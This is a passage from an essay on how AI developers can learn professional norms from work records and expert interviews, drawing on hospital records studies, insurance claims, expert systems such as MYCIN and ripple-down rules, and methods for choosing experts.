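People also leave evidence in records without meaning to. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) studied 272 kinds of laboratory test and all 669,452 eligible patients seen during one year at two Boston hospitals. After allowing for age, sex and race, they found that for 233 of the tests, having the test on record, regardless of its result, was associated with whether the patient was alive three years later. Patients who had the test were less likely to be alive for 211 of these tests and more likely for the other 22, which included cholesterol tests and others that doctors order at routine checkups.

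Agniel and colleagues then compared each test's result with its timing, such as the hour, the day of the week and the interval since the previous test. One or both improved the prediction for 174 tests, and timing was the better predictor for 118 of those. For example, among patients with a normal white blood cell count from a test at 4 a.m., 85.4% survived. Among patients tested at 4 p.m., 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count survived, as did 91.4% of those with a high count. Doctors rarely order blood tests in the middle of the night for people who seem well. Whether the patient was staying in the hospital explained only part of the difference.

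These models were deliberately simple and used one kind of test at a time, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much timing would add to a model with the whole chart. It does show that an order for a test carries information about the doctor's judgment. A model can use that judgment as long as doctors keep deciding which tests to order, but if the hospital asks the model which patients need a blood test at 4 a.m., there is no order for it to learn from.

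### Predicting the wrong thing

When choosing what a model should predict, developers are often drawn to whatever is plentiful in the records. American health systems used a commercial algorithm to find patients with complex needs who should get extra help. It predicted the cost of their care, which by some measures had looked like an effective stand-in for health. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Because of unequal access to care, health systems spent less on Black patients, so the algorithm rated them as needing less help. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

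In a claims archive, the payment is the equivalent of cost. Ross found that adjusters paid more to injured people with lawyers, so a model trained to reproduce payments would learn to offer less to people without lawyers. Adjusters may routinely do this without believing that a good adjuster should.

Even selecting the cases can bias the results. *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making* gives the example of albumin and a cheaper fluid, both used to treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Because albumin costs more, hospitals are more likely to enter a billing code for sepsis when they use it. Among patients given the cheaper fluid, only the most severe cases get the code. A researcher who selects patients by that code will compare albumin patients of mixed severity with very sick patients given the cheaper fluid, and will overestimate the benefit of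 albumin. *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records* (Hripcsak, Knirsch and colleagues, 2011) found that a naive automatic selection of pneumonia cases came close to a carefully checked one, but errors in a minority of cases still changed the measured death rate substantially.

### What a language model adds

These studies used statistical models with little or no knowledge beyond the dataset. A language model's training includes medical textbooks, so it could reject the asthma rule even if every chart it was trained on supported the rule. It can also use notes, which may mention intensive care when the table of features does not.

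Textbooks and written notes help a model little with an unwritten norm. A model can use textbooks to correct a false pattern about asthma because doctors have written down that asthma is dangerous, but no textbook gives the standard by which nurses on one ward judge a colleague who waited too long to call. Notes help only where their writers included the cue. In the tutoring study by Cho and colleagues, a language model extracted a useful guide from experts' behavior, but a written tutoring exchange normally contains the pupil's mistake, which is what the tutor is responding to. A nursing chart often omits what the nurse was responding to.

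A language model trained to continue nurses' charts learns to write what nurses write. Nurses told Ngin that they chart more for lawyers than for each other. If this is true, the model will become good at writing for lawyers.

### Reading worry from charting

Records can still carry a good deal of unwritten judgment. One example is CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs, or registered nurses), a hospital warning system. Unlike most warning scores, it takes the nurse's behavior into account, according to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* (Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues, 2021).

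The CONCERN system counts how often a nurse measured each vital sign over the past 12 hours and checks whether she did so at unusual times, but it ignores the values. It also counts the comments she attached to readings, the notes she wrote, the as-needed drugs she gave and the scheduled drugs she held back. Hospitals require a minimum of charting, so a nurse who does more has probably seen something she thinks needs watching. CONCERN also searches her notes for topics such as an abnormal mental state or a general concern. It then displays a green, yellow or red risk level to the whole care team.

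Rossetti and colleagues compared how well CONCERN and two widely used scores based on vital signs separated patients who later had a serious event from those who did not. A red CONCERN level 48 hours before an event was about as informative as a high score on either of the others 6 hours before. However, the serious events included emergency team calls and unplanned transfers to intensive care as well as deaths, cardiac arrests and sepsis. Staff worry is one reason for such calls and transfers, so CONCERN was partly predicting the actions of worried staff.

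A randomized trial of CONCERN, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, covered 74 hospital units in two health systems and about 60,000 admissions, according to the medical research digest NEJM Journal Watch. In the units assigned to CONCERN, 0.55% of patients died in the hospital, compared with 0.95% in the others, a difference of one death for every 250 patients. Patients in the CONCERN units also had shorter stays.

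This trial is much better evidence than most prediction models get, and it is evidence that models can learn some of what nurses know from charts. But the researchers randomized units, so the number of independent comparisons is much closer to 74 than to 60,000. Charting rules and software also differ between hospitals, and a pattern that signals worry in these two hospital systems may be routine elsewhere. Finally, the trial compared units with and without the whole prediction system, so it cannot separate the benefit of detecting a nurse's worry from the benefit of prompting the team to look at a patient again.

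Late charting is another difficulty. When Rossetti and colleagues tested the system with 17 nurses and 6 physicians in simulated cases, some participants warned that nurses often enter data afterward in batches, a practice the Belgian observers had also seen was common. Nurses might also chart differently once they know that extra entries can turn an icon red.

### Why worry does not reveal its reason

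A nurse might count a patient's breaths at 2:00, 2:30 and 3:00 a.m. when the ward requires a count every four hours. She is probably worried, perhaps because she saw that his skin was grey or his daughter said he wasn't himself. Or the surgeon may have asked her to keep an eye on him, or she may be newly qualified and check everybody this often. The entries look the same in all four cases. CONCERN does not need to distinguish them, because it only has to predict whether such entries tend to come before trouble. But a developer who wants a model to learn when a good nurse would worry needs to know why she made the extra counts.

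Rossetti and colleagues list several obstacles to measuring expertise from computer records. Experts may act on observations that they never recorded or were not conscious of, they often cannot name their cues, and an expert's action sometimes looks the same as a beginner's. One of their strongest signals was the number of comments that nurses attached to oxygen readings. Nurses explained that they typically use these comments to tell a doctor that they keep having to turn up the oxygen to hold the reading at normal, so the reading by itself looks fine. As with asthma, the researchers found the pattern in the data, but practitioners had to explain it.

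CONCERN also depends on nurses continuing to do the work. In Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, Rossetti says the system "would not work without the decisions and expert opinions" that nurses enter. CONCERN passes a nurse's worry on to her colleagues. A model that took over her rounds would not have her charting to draw on, so it would have to identify what is worrying on its own.

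### Two policies that fit every file

Work records often fail to identify a norm in the statistical sense, meaning that no amount of similar records would settle what the norm is. This happens because the same recorded actions fit several norms, and the records lack the cases that would distinguish them.

Imagine an insurer with an archive of claims for burst pipes. They include 4,000 items above the 300-dollar threshold for proof of purchase. Adjusters waived the receipt for some items and asked for it for others. Two policies could explain what they did:

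- **Household policy:** waive the receipt for anything that nearly every household owns.
- **Inspection policy:** waive the receipt for anything that the company's inspector saw damaged in the home.

When the inspector came, the refrigerators and washing machines were always still there because they are heavy, but the watches and cameras had always disappeared in the cleanup.

| Type of item | Items in the archive | Household policy | Inspection policy |
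|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, seen by the inspector | 2,600 | Waive | Waive |
| Unusual, not seen | 1,400 | Ask | Ask |
| Ordinary, not seen | 0 | Waive | Ask |
| Unusual, seen | 0 | Ask | Waive |

The two policies agree on all 4,000 items but differ on a later claim. A family with a flooded kitchen reports that their refrigerator, full of rotting food, went to the dump two days before the inspector arrived. Under the household policy the adjuster pays for it without a receipt, while under the inspection policy she writes to the family to ask for proof that they owned it.

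A short calculation shows why a bigger archive would not help. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two explanations change with each new observation as follows:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the observation under the first explanation ÷ probability under the second)

Suppose adjusters follow their policy 95% of the time and make random exceptions otherwise. For every item in the archive, both policies give the adjuster's action the same probability. The ratio of the two probabilities is therefore 1, and the archive leaves the odds unchanged whether it holds four thousand items or four million. Now suppose an adjuster waives the receipt for the refrigerator at the dump. The household policy gives this a probability of 0.95 and the inspection policy 0.05. The ratio is 19, so even odds become 19 to 1 in favor of the household policy. This one case is better evidence of which policy the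 adjuster follows than the whole archive. In practice there would be more than two candidate policies, and different adjusters might follow different ones, so a developer would need more than one such case.

A model trained on the archive will still produce an answer for the refrigerator at the dump. The answer may depend on which feature was easier to learn from the wording of the files, or on the model's earlier training data. Testing the model on other files from the archive won't show whether it learned the wrong policy, because both policies do equally well on them.

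The files lack cases in which a family threw something away before the inspector saw it, possibly because experienced adjusters phone the family on the first day and tell them to keep everything. Adding more detail to the files would not solve this either, since they already state what each item was and whether the inspector saw it. The pneumonia researchers could not send asthmatics home to see what happened, but a developer can describe the refrigerator at the dump to an adjuster and ask what she would do.

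### The market for workplace traces

AI companies are buying records of work. According to a Wired report summarized in Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*, the training-data company Handshake AI and OpenAI have asked contractors to upload real work from past or current jobs. They want both the original request and the finished file, and OpenAI provides a tool to help contractors remove confidential details.

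Pairing the request with the result is better than collecting only finished documents, because it gives the model a task and an example of how a professional did it. The pair still omits what the paralegal told the lawyer in person about her witness. Contractors also choose what to upload, and they will probably choose work they are proud of and free to share, which rules out the witness memo.

Companies that have closed are another source of work records. SimpleClosure, which helps founders shut down their businesses, has opened a marketplace called Asset Hub. TechSpot reports that the marketplace licenses source code, emails, documents and Slack messages after removing personal information. One seller was cielo24, a transcription and captioning company. Its 13 years of records included jokes on Slack and emails about internal victories and frustrations, according to the Forbes article quoted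 in beSpacific's *AI's New Training Data*.

Chat messages are a better source of norms than official files, because colleagues write them to each other. An insurer's Slack could easily contain a message like "Just pay it, nobody keeps a receipt for a fridge", which includes the reason as well as the decision. But the chat archives sold for AI training come from failed startups, few of which employed ward nurses or claims adjusters. Removing names can also make it harder to tell whether a remark came from a respected senior colleague or a trainee. The people who wrote the messages did not expect their employers to sell the archives, and employees who learn of such sales may make their frankest remarks elsewhere.

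Recording employees' screens would capture more of the process. A recording could show that the adjuster opened the inspector's photographs before she waived the receipt, or that she typed a question about the watch and deleted it. Knowing whether she opened the photographs would help distinguish the household policy from the inspection policy, since someone following the household policy has less reason to open them. The recording would not show how she handles the refrigerator at the dump if no such claim came in while it ran, and it would miss anything she settled by phone.

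Companies also pay for professionals' time. Mercor, a startup that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Gizmodo's *Failed Companies Are Selling Old Slack Chats and Email Archives* mentions a price of $100,000 for a defunct company's archive. At Mercor's average, before its own fees, that would pay for about 750 contractor-days. A developer could use that time to ask adjusters about cases that no archive contains.

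## What builders of expert systems learned about questioning experts

In the 1970s and 1980s, programmers had to question specialists to build expert systems, which are programs that solve problems in a narrow field by applying a specialist's knowledge, usually in the form of if-then rules. The rules make up a knowledge base. A separate part, the inference engine, works out which rules apply to a case and combines their conclusions. For the burst pipe, one rule might be "If an item cost more than 300 dollars and few households own one, then ask for proof of purchase." Few doctors or lawyers could program, so a knowledge engineer questioned them and turned their answers into rules. Developers of language models still need specialists' answers, though they no longer need to turn them into rules.

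### Correcting MYCIN

MYCIN was a Stanford University program of the 1970s that advised doctors on antibiotics for blood infections and meningitis. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter from its builders' history of the project, explains how they obtained its rules. The hardest part was helping the experts organize what they knew. An expert then proposed a rule, and the engineer entered it and reran old cases to see whether it had broken anything. The expert tried new cases until the program made a mistake, and they repeated the process.

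The builders had assumed that an expert could write each rule without looking at the others. But each rule included a number for how strongly its evidence supported its conclusion, and experts found this number hard to choose. Some did better when they saw similar rules and could rank the new evidence against theirs. Pairwise comparisons of model responses also rely on the fact that people find it easier to say which of two things is stronger than to say how strong one is.

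Davis (1979), in *Interactive Transfer of Expertise*, describes TEIRESIAS, a program that was meant to let a doctor correct MYCIN without an engineer. In his demonstration, MYCIN attributes a patient's blood infection to *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas*. The expert replies that *Pseudomonas* is wrong and that two other bacteria are missing. They then trace the error together:

1. TEIRESIAS displays the rule that led to *Pseudomonas*. It applies only when the organism's broader category is unknown. The expert accepts the rule but says MYCIN should have been able to work out the category, Enterobacteriaceae.
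2. TEIRESIAS displays two rules that could have established this category, marking the condition that each failed to meet. The expert says that both rules are correct and that neither should have applied here, so a rule must be missing.
3. The expert types the missing rule in English. If the infection is a primary bacteremia and the culture came from a normally sterile site, there is strong evidence (0.8) for the category.
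4. TEIRESIAS compares this with similar rules, most of which also mention where the organism entered the body. It suggests adding the digestive tract, which is what the expert had entered for this patient, and he agrees.
5. The expert types his reason for adding the rule. TEIRESIAS stores it with the case and reruns the consultation, and all three errors disappear.

Davis contrasts this with asking an expert, "What should I know about the patient?" It is much easier to look at one mistake, with all the facts and the program's reasoning, and say what knowledge the program lacked. A nurse, for example, can object to a model's advice to wait an hour with the grey patient. Asking about a specific mistake can also draw out a rule that nobody has put into words before.

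Davis had TEIRESIAS ask for the reason behind a rule because MYCIN's experts had sometimes been astonished by an old rule that seemed to make little sense, and had wondered why anyone added it.

The demonstration doesn't show that a doctor could produce a rule that nobody had yet written. Davis created the error by deleting a rule that MYCIN already had, and according to the log, he was also the expert who replaced it. The specialists who worked on MYCIN never routinely used all of TEIRESIAS, although its builders considered the experiment a success and reused much of the code.

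### The bottleneck

Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, gave the best-known account of why this work was so slow. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977), he argued that a program's power comes mainly from its knowledge of its field and only secondarily from its reasoning methods. Progress would then depend on how quickly people could put knowledge into programs, so he called knowledge acquisition the bottleneck. He later compared the work to mining jewels out of experts' heads one by one. Two other builders, Duda and Gaschnig, estimated in 1981 that producing a few hundred rules could take several months of an expert's time and even more of the system builder's.

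If an expert has never formulated a rule, as Davis thought was common, she formulates it during the interview, and the result depends on what the engineer asks. *Knowledge Engineering* refers to the "transfer and transformation" of expertise. The metaphor of a bottleneck, by contrast, suggests that the knowledge is already in the expert's head, in which case more engineers or better software would solve the problem.

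In *The nature of expertise and its elicitation for business expert systems*, D'Agapeyeff drew on the practice of one experienced company and suggested that elicitation could be fairly simple, difficult or virtually impossible, depending on the expert and the expertise. The adjuster's refrigerator norm is probably simple to elicit, while her suspicion about the watch is probably much harder.

### Statements per minute

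Engineers relied mostly on interviews and rarely tested whether another method would work better. The psychologist Robert Hoffman did test this, for the US Army. In *Methodological preliminaries to the development of an expert system* (1984), he tried several methods on experts who interpret aerial photographs. He counted how many statements per minute reflected an inference, such as "probably 10 to 15 inches of rain per year", rather than a description, such as "sharp ridges". He later raised the question with a wider readership in *AI Magazine* (1987).

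| Method | Participants and time | Inference-related statements per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting a list of rules compiled from textbooks | One expert, about 10 hours | 1.2 |
| Describing an unfamiliar place from photographs seen for one minute, without maps | Two experts, about 15 minutes per place | 1.9 and 2.9 |
| Discussing a tough case | Two interpreters, 60 minutes | 1.8 |

The tough case was a naval airfield that a weather balloon company had taken over and partly built on. Hoffman used such cases because he thought experts reveal their finer reasoning only on unusual problems, which are rare in ordinary work. The Critical Decision Method, an interview about one difficult real case, follows a similar idea.

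These rates are not a sound basis for ranking the methods. Hoffman counted only changes to the textbook material for the list, but every inference-related statement for the other two methods, including any that a textbook would have supplied. The list also took about 60 hours to compile, and including those hours lowers its rate to about 0.15 changes a minute (640 in 70 hours). Transcribing a tape took two minutes for each minute of speech, which lowers the rates for the photographs to about 0.6 and 1.0, not counting the time needed to sort the statements. Each method also used only one or two experts, so a talkative expert could account for the whole difference.

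Hoffman's result for the list matters more for unwritten norms than his rates do. The expert changed or deleted about 30% of 1,427 entries taken from published texts and added 209 of his own. Many changes concerned how often something was true. For example, he changed a statement that certain dunes can occur in clusters to say that they usually do. Some changes may reflect only where this expert had worked. Still, a developer could ask an adjuster to review a claims manual in the same way, since correcting a sentence is easier than thinking of one. The method would miss norms on subjects that the manual doesn't mention.

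Burton, Shadbolt and colleagues (1990), in *The efficacy of knowledge elicitation techniques*, made a broader comparison, with eight experts in each of two fields where the work was to classify things. They compared four techniques:

- In a structured interview, the engineer works through planned questions.
- In protocol analysis, the expert thinks aloud while solving a problem, and the engineer analyzes the transcript.
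- In a card sort, the expert repeatedly sorts cards naming the things in the field into piles, and explains the basis for each sort.
- In laddering, the engineer starts from one item and uses set prompts to move up to the class it belongs to, down to examples and across to its neighbours.

Protocol analysis, in which experts think aloud as they work, was the least efficient method, although engineers commonly used it. This finding is about classification, for which card sorts and laddering seem well suited. Thinking aloud may do better for work in which the order of steps matters, such as deciding whom to phone first.

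Burton and colleagues also put people who knew nothing about a field through knowledge elicitation, and they produced plausible knowledge bases from common sense. This matters to anyone buying expert data, because a reviewer from outside the profession cannot tell from plausibility whether a contributor has ever done the job. One precaution is to put the same questions to a few people who have never handled a claim. Answers that both groups give may be true, but they are no evidence that the adjusters have revealed anything particular to their trade. Answers that only the adjusters give are more promising, and the developer can check them against the adjusters' decisions on new cases.

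Results also vary with the knowledge engineer. For *Comparing knowledge elicitation techniques*, Schweickert, Burton and colleagues questioned experts on lighting for industrial inspection and had two knowledge engineers independently extract rules from the transcripts, which lets researchers see how far the rules depend on who reads the transcript. The medium used to question experts may matter less, at least for sorting. In *A comparison of sorting techniques in knowledge acquisition*, Rugg, Corbridge and colleagues found no significant difference in the types of knowledge people revealed by sorting objects, cards or labels on a screen.

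None of these studies found a single best method. *First generation expert systems* (1988), a review of the methods, concluded that each had some value but none was better in every situation. It also noted that builders tended to overvalue textbooks and experts' own accounts of how they solve problems. According to Shadbolt, O'Hara and Crow (1999), most elicitation still used a small set of techniques that had been fairly constant since the late 1980s, including protocol analysis, laddering and repertory grids (which record the distinctions people draw when comparing things).

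### Rules for settling claims

The expert systems closest to the adjuster's and paralegal's work came from the RAND Corporation. Waterman and Peterson (1980) introduced LDS in *Rule-Based Models of Legal Expertise*. The program modelled expertise in product liability, the law on injuries from defective goods. They wanted to see how a change in legal doctrine would alter settlements.

Most claims settle before trial, so court decisions would not have told Waterman and Peterson enough. For *Models of Legal Decisionmaking* (1981), they therefore asked professionals how they work at each stage of settlement. According to *Litigation Risk|Cost Analysis Techniques*, lawyers and insurance adjusters described how they would try to settle hypothetical cases, and the researchers turned the descriptions into if-then rules. Some rules came from law and others from experience, so the program could include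 both a rule about defective design and an adjuster's habit of offering more when the claimant has a good lawyer. The program also had a schema that organized the facts and issues of a case, which is described in *Evaluating Civil Claims* (1985).

Hypothetical cases can fill gaps in the files, but an adjuster asked how she would settle one may describe how she thinks a good adjuster should settle it. Her answer is useful to a developer who wants norms, provided nobody mistakes it for a record of what she does. Ross, who studied adjusters at work, found that they often simplified the law to close their files, and an adjuster may not volunteer this to a researcher.

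*New Tools for Reducing Civil Litigation Expenses* (Peterson, 1983) listed four ways of using computers, including rule-based modelling and the analysis of closed claims. Each of these two can be used to check the other, since closed files show what the insurer paid and the rules offer reasons for it. *Expert system for evaluating product liability claims* describes another product liability system, whose builders interviewed litigators, adjusters, product experts and managers. These groups want different things from a settlement, so a system that combines their answers needs to record who gave each one.

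Colossus shows what can happen to adjusters' judgments after an insurer starts to use them. An Australian government insurer developed the program in the late 1980s, drawing on the judgments of experienced claims staff, and American insurers later adopted it. Its vendor treated the rules as trade secrets, so little is public about how the developers questioned those staff. An adjuster enters the claimant's injuries, treatment and lasting effects. Colossus converts these into severity points and recommends a payment range, mainly for pain and suffering.

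The points have no dollar value until the insurer tunes the program by comparing them with the amounts it paid on past claims, or with the values that a group of its adjusters puts on sample claims. Suppose a neck injury scores 40 points and past claims averaged 250 dollars a point. The program would suggest 10,000 dollars. If the insurer left out court awards and claimants with lawyers, the average might fall to 180 dollars a point. The program would then suggest 7,200 dollars for the same injury, even though what the experts taught it about injuries had not changed.

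In *Delay, Deny, Defend* (2010), the law professor Jay Feinman argued that insurers used such software to hold payments down, and policyholders alleged the same in an Arkansas class action, *Hensley v. Computer Sciences Corporation*. In 2010, after an examination on behalf of 45 states, the insurer Allstate agreed to pay $10 million and change how it managed Colossus. The regulators found that Allstate had failed to tune the program consistently across its regions, but they did not find systematic underpayment. The settlement required a uniform method for choosing the claims used in tuning.

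Experts who give judgments to an AI developer are in a similar position. The nurses on the surgical ward, for example, did not choose the penalty β that determined how far their votes changed the model. A developer should therefore show practitioners the finished model's decisions as well as their own interview answers.

### Ripple-down rules

Paul Compton, an Australian computer scientist, took a different lesson from maintaining GARVAN-ES1, an expert system that wrote comments on thyroid tests for doctors at a Sydney hospital. Experts accepted about 96% of its reports when it went into use. Raising this to 99.7% took years and roughly doubled the knowledge base, because engineers had to keep revising rules without breaking the ones that worked.

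In *A Philosophical Basis for Knowledge Acquisition* (1990), Compton and Bob Jansen argued that experts do not report how they reached a conclusion. They justify it, and the justification depends on whom they are talking to and which alternative they are arguing against. Compton and Jansen therefore designed a method, ripple-down rules, that asks an expert only to say why this case differs from that one. It works as follows:

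1. The program gives a conclusion on a real case, and the expert sees that it is wrong.
2. The program retrieves the earlier case for which someone wrote the rule that has just misfired, and lists the differences between the two.
3. The expert gives the right conclusion and picks one or more differences that justify it.
4. The program adds this as an exception to the rule that misfired and stores the new case with it. The earlier case stays with the earlier rule.

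The old rule stays unchanged. The system checks the exception only after that rule has applied, and the exception cannot change the conclusion on the earlier case because that case lacks the feature the expert picked.

Suppose an adjuster teaches such a program when to ask for receipts. She starts with a claim for a watch and writes Rule 1, which asks for a receipt. The next claim is for a family's refrigerator. The program asks for a receipt, and she objects. The list of differences between the two claims shows that nearly every household owns a refrigerator and that the inspector saw the refrigerator but never saw the watch. She picks the first difference as the condition for Rule 2, which waives the receipt. Later, a tenant in a furnished flat claims for a refrigerator. The program waives the receipt, but the adjuster wants one because the refrigerator probably belongs to the landlord.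 The furnished flat distinguishes this claim from the family's, so she makes it the condition for Rule 3, which asks for a receipt.

| Rule | Where it applies | Condition | Conclusion | Stored case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All items | Cost more than 300 dollars | Ask for a receipt | Watch, 900 dollars |
| 2 | Exception to Rule 1 | Nearly every household owns one | Waive the receipt | Family's refrigerator, 700 dollars |
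| 3 | Exception to Rule 2 | The home was let furnished | Ask for a receipt | Tenant's refrigerator, 700 dollars |

A homeowner claims for a 500-dollar washing machine. Rules 1 and 2 apply and Rule 3 does not, so the program waives the receipt. For a tenant's camera, Rule 1 applies but Rule 2 does not, so the program requires a receipt without checking Rule 3.

When the adjuster picked a difference for Rule 2, she also chose between the household policy and the inspection policy, which could not be distinguished using four thousand archived items. Her choice is still only a justification, so the developer should check it by giving her the claim for the refrigerator at the dump. The program is also limited to listing differences that somebody entered. If the file does not mention that the flat was furnished, the adjuster has to notice the gap and add the fact.

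The pathology systems show how quickly experts can work this way. PEIRS, which Compton and colleagues built for chemical pathology reports at the same hospital, went into use with about 200 rules. Over four years, pathologists brought the total to more than 2,000, at about three minutes a rule, or roughly 100 hours. *Experience with Ripple-Down Rules* (2006), by Compton and colleagues, reports that one laboratory using a commercial successor added over 16,000 rules in 29 months, while the system interpreted six million cases.

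These times leave out the reading of reports to find mistakes, which pathologists already did in their jobs. An insurer whose supervisors already review files could find mistakes the same way, but a developer who hires adjusters by the hour would have to pay for the review. Pathology is also easier because most of the relevant facts come as numbers, whereas a nurse correcting advice about the grey patient would first have to describe him.

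### Forsythe in the laboratory

From the mid-1980s, the anthropologist Diana Forsythe did fieldwork among people who built expert systems, including a group at Stanford. In *Engineering Knowledge* (1993), she argued that they treated knowledge as something in one person's head that an engineer could extract and put into a machine. The builders preferred what experts could state as general rules, and gave little attention to what experts did in practice, whom they consulted and how colleagues settled disagreements. The programs left out what the builders ignored.

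Forsythe found that the engineers described their own work in the same way. When she asked what they did, they talked about writing programs and solving problems. She saw them spend much of the day on meetings, messages and visitors, which they did not count as real work. If they left out the social side when describing their own jobs, they were unlikely to ask about it when they interviewed a nurse.

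The engineers usually answered that they were building tools and did not need a complete theory of knowledge, so a simplification was acceptable if the system performed well. They had some evidence for this. In a blinded test that Victor Yu and colleagues published in 1979, specialists rated 65% of MYCIN's treatment recommendations for meningitis cases as acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for individual members of the Stanford faculty.

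But hospitals never put MYCIN into routine use, partly because of the computers of the time and worries about legal responsibility. The test measured whether the program chose suitable drugs from a written description of the patient, but it couldn't show whether the advice would fit into a doctor's day, so both sides can be right about MYCIN. The engineers' defence is much weaker when a system has to learn a professional norm, because it must also learn how colleagues react. An engineer who asked the paralegal only how she evaluates a witness would never learn that she reports her doubts aloud.

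Some engineers took the criticism seriously. In 1989, Bruce Buchanan, one of MYCIN's builders, wrote a paper with Forsythe on the pitfalls of knowledge acquisition. It treated interviewing as a skill with its own methods, which engineers could learn from the social sciences.

### From rules to training data

A developer training a language model no longer has to fit everything an expert says into a rule. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the MYCIN team's assessment, says that keeping all knowledge in rules and tables somewhat limited what the team could express. Demonstrations and comparisons can include details such as the patient's words, his skin colour and the nurse's hesitation. But written rules were easier to check, because TEIRESIAS translated each new rule back into English and the expert could see when it didn't match what he meant. Nobody can read a norm off a trained model in this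 way, so the interviewer should still write down what she thinks the expert meant and ask him to correct it.

Asking about a failed case works at least as well with a language model, which can in seconds produce a wrong answer for an expert to object to. TEIRESIAS could trace a wrong answer to a faulty rule, but the developer of a language model usually cannot. The developer can instead borrow from ripple-down rules and show the expert the failure beside a similar case that the model got right, then ask what distinguishes them. The expert's answer also provides training data. Asking for a receipt is the better response in the furnished flat and the worse one in the family's own home, and these two comparisons differ only in the feature that the adjuster named.

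However, training does not confine an exception to its own branch. After learning about furnished flats, a model might start asking every tenant for receipts, even for things that tenants normally own. MYCIN's builders reran old cases after every change because rules interacted in ways they had not expected, and a developer training a model has more reason to do the same. The cases stored with each correction make a good test set if the developer keeps some of them out of training.

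Some developers have returned to the knowledge engineer's interview. In *BC Protocol*, Zou and Xu (2026) propose pairing an expert with an engineer and turning their recorded conversation into examples of step-by-step reasoning. They compared 20 examples from such conversations about fiction with 20 that the same expert wrote alone. Three language models scored the examples from conversations higher for natural reasoning, at 4.80 against 1.30, but rated the solo examples as containing more information. Differences in the completeness of the reasoning could have been due to chance.

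Zou and Xu played the engineer and the expert themselves. The large difference is also hard to interpret, because any conversation sounds more like live thinking than an edited text does. Their explanation is still consistent with MYCIN's history: experts writing alone skip steps they consider obvious, and a partner who does not understand makes them go back. That partner has to know enough to ask a sensible question, but not so much that she fills in the answer herself.

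## Choosing the experts, the cases and the terms of participation

Before interviewing anyone, a developer who wants to know when nurses call a surgeon has to find nurses, decide whose judgment to rely on, choose which cases to ask about and give the nurses a reason to answer frankly. Mistakes here are hard to notice later because an interview with the wrong person can seem to go very well, as Burton and colleagues found with novices.

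### Whose judgment to rely on

Recruiters often go by years of service, which they can check on a CV. OpenAI, for example, required at least four years in the occupation from the people who wrote tasks for GDPval, its test of models on professional work. A minimum makes sense because a nurse needs time on a ward to learn what her colleagues will hold against her. Extra years beyond that are weak evidence of expertise. Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005) reviewed 62 evaluations of how doctors' experience relates to the quality of their care. Doctors with more years in practice did worse on every outcome in 32 of these and better on every outcome in only one. But many of the evaluations tested knowledge of current guidelines, and a doctor who is out of date on those can still be the person everyone asks about a difficult family.

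Measured outcomes are mostly noise for a single practitioner, even though they look more objective. Suppose 1% of surgical patients die and a nurse looks after 300 a year. An average nurse would expect three deaths a year, but by luck alone would see one or none in about 20% of years. A nurse who halved the risk would see one or none in 56% of years. If one nurse in ten were that good and the rest were average, about three quarters of the nurses with such a year would be average. An adjuster's figures, such as files closed and money paid, measure what her employer wants, which may not be what her colleagues respect.

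The psychologists James Shanteau and David Weiss proposed a test that doesn't require knowing how the cases turned out. Each candidate judges a set of cases and later judges the same cases again. The tester measures how much her judgments vary from case to case, then divides that by how much they vary when she judges the same case again. A high ratio means that she tells cases apart consistently. A low ratio is a good reason to leave a candidate out, but a high one is not enough to include her, because she may be consistently applying an irrelevant rule. An insurance adjuster would get a perfect score, for example, if she demanded receipts only from claimants whose surnames began with a vowel.

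Peer nomination is the best way to choose experts on norms, because a norm depends on what colleagues will accept. It works better with a specific question, such as "Whom do you ask when you can't decide whether to ring the surgeon?", than with a request to name the best nurse. But people nominate their friends and those who agree with them, so a developer should collect names from different shifts and grades, and include one or two respected people known to dissent.

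The people a profession serves know things that colleagues never see, such as how the adjuster sounded when she asked about the watch. But they don't see most of the rest of the work, and a claimant may simply prefer an adjuster who pays everything. Their opinions are most useful as a check on norms that benefit the profession but disadvantage other people.

### Why a doctor cannot stand in for a nurse

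A hospital may offer a developer a doctor instead of a nurse, and a law firm may offer a lawyer instead of a paralegal. But a doctor knows only about the calls that nurses make to him. He doesn't see the cases in which a nurse decides not to call, or hear what other nurses think of her for waiting. Some of the nurses' norms are also about doctors, and a doctor is unlikely to volunteer that nurses insist on written orders from doctors who later deny their spoken ones.

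Research at a fashion company shows how far senior people's accounts can be from practice. *Eliciting Domain Expertise in the Absence of Formal Authority*, by Narayanan, Vendraminelli and Karunakaran, follows the company's AI developers from 2019 to 2023. In one project, the developers wanted to help about 180 shops schedule their staff. The finance managers, who shared an office with the developers, suspected that some store managers lacked skill. A district manager described an official procedure in which store managers used a spreadsheet to find the maximum hours they could assign.

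In the shops, however, the developers found that one store manager had scheduled 2,116 hours in a week when the spreadsheet allowed 1,814. Another admitted typing in numbers until the spreadsheet showed the right target. The store managers cared most about keeping their senior salespeople motivated. These employees' contracts allowed anything from 30 to 40 hours, but one manager insisted that they "always get 40 hours". The developers learned of this unwritten norm by visiting the people who followed it.

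### How many people and how many workplaces

The same developers had more success with the company's ten allocators, who decided how much stock to send to each shop. The allocators' accounts were so similar that the developers could concentrate on the few who explained themselves best. Store managers varied much more. Some shops had two people at work and others had more than seventy on the roster, and experienced managers had more freedom to negotiate extra hours. The developers sorted the shops into nine groups by productivity and tried to interview one manager from each, but they reached only five and remained unsure what they had missed.

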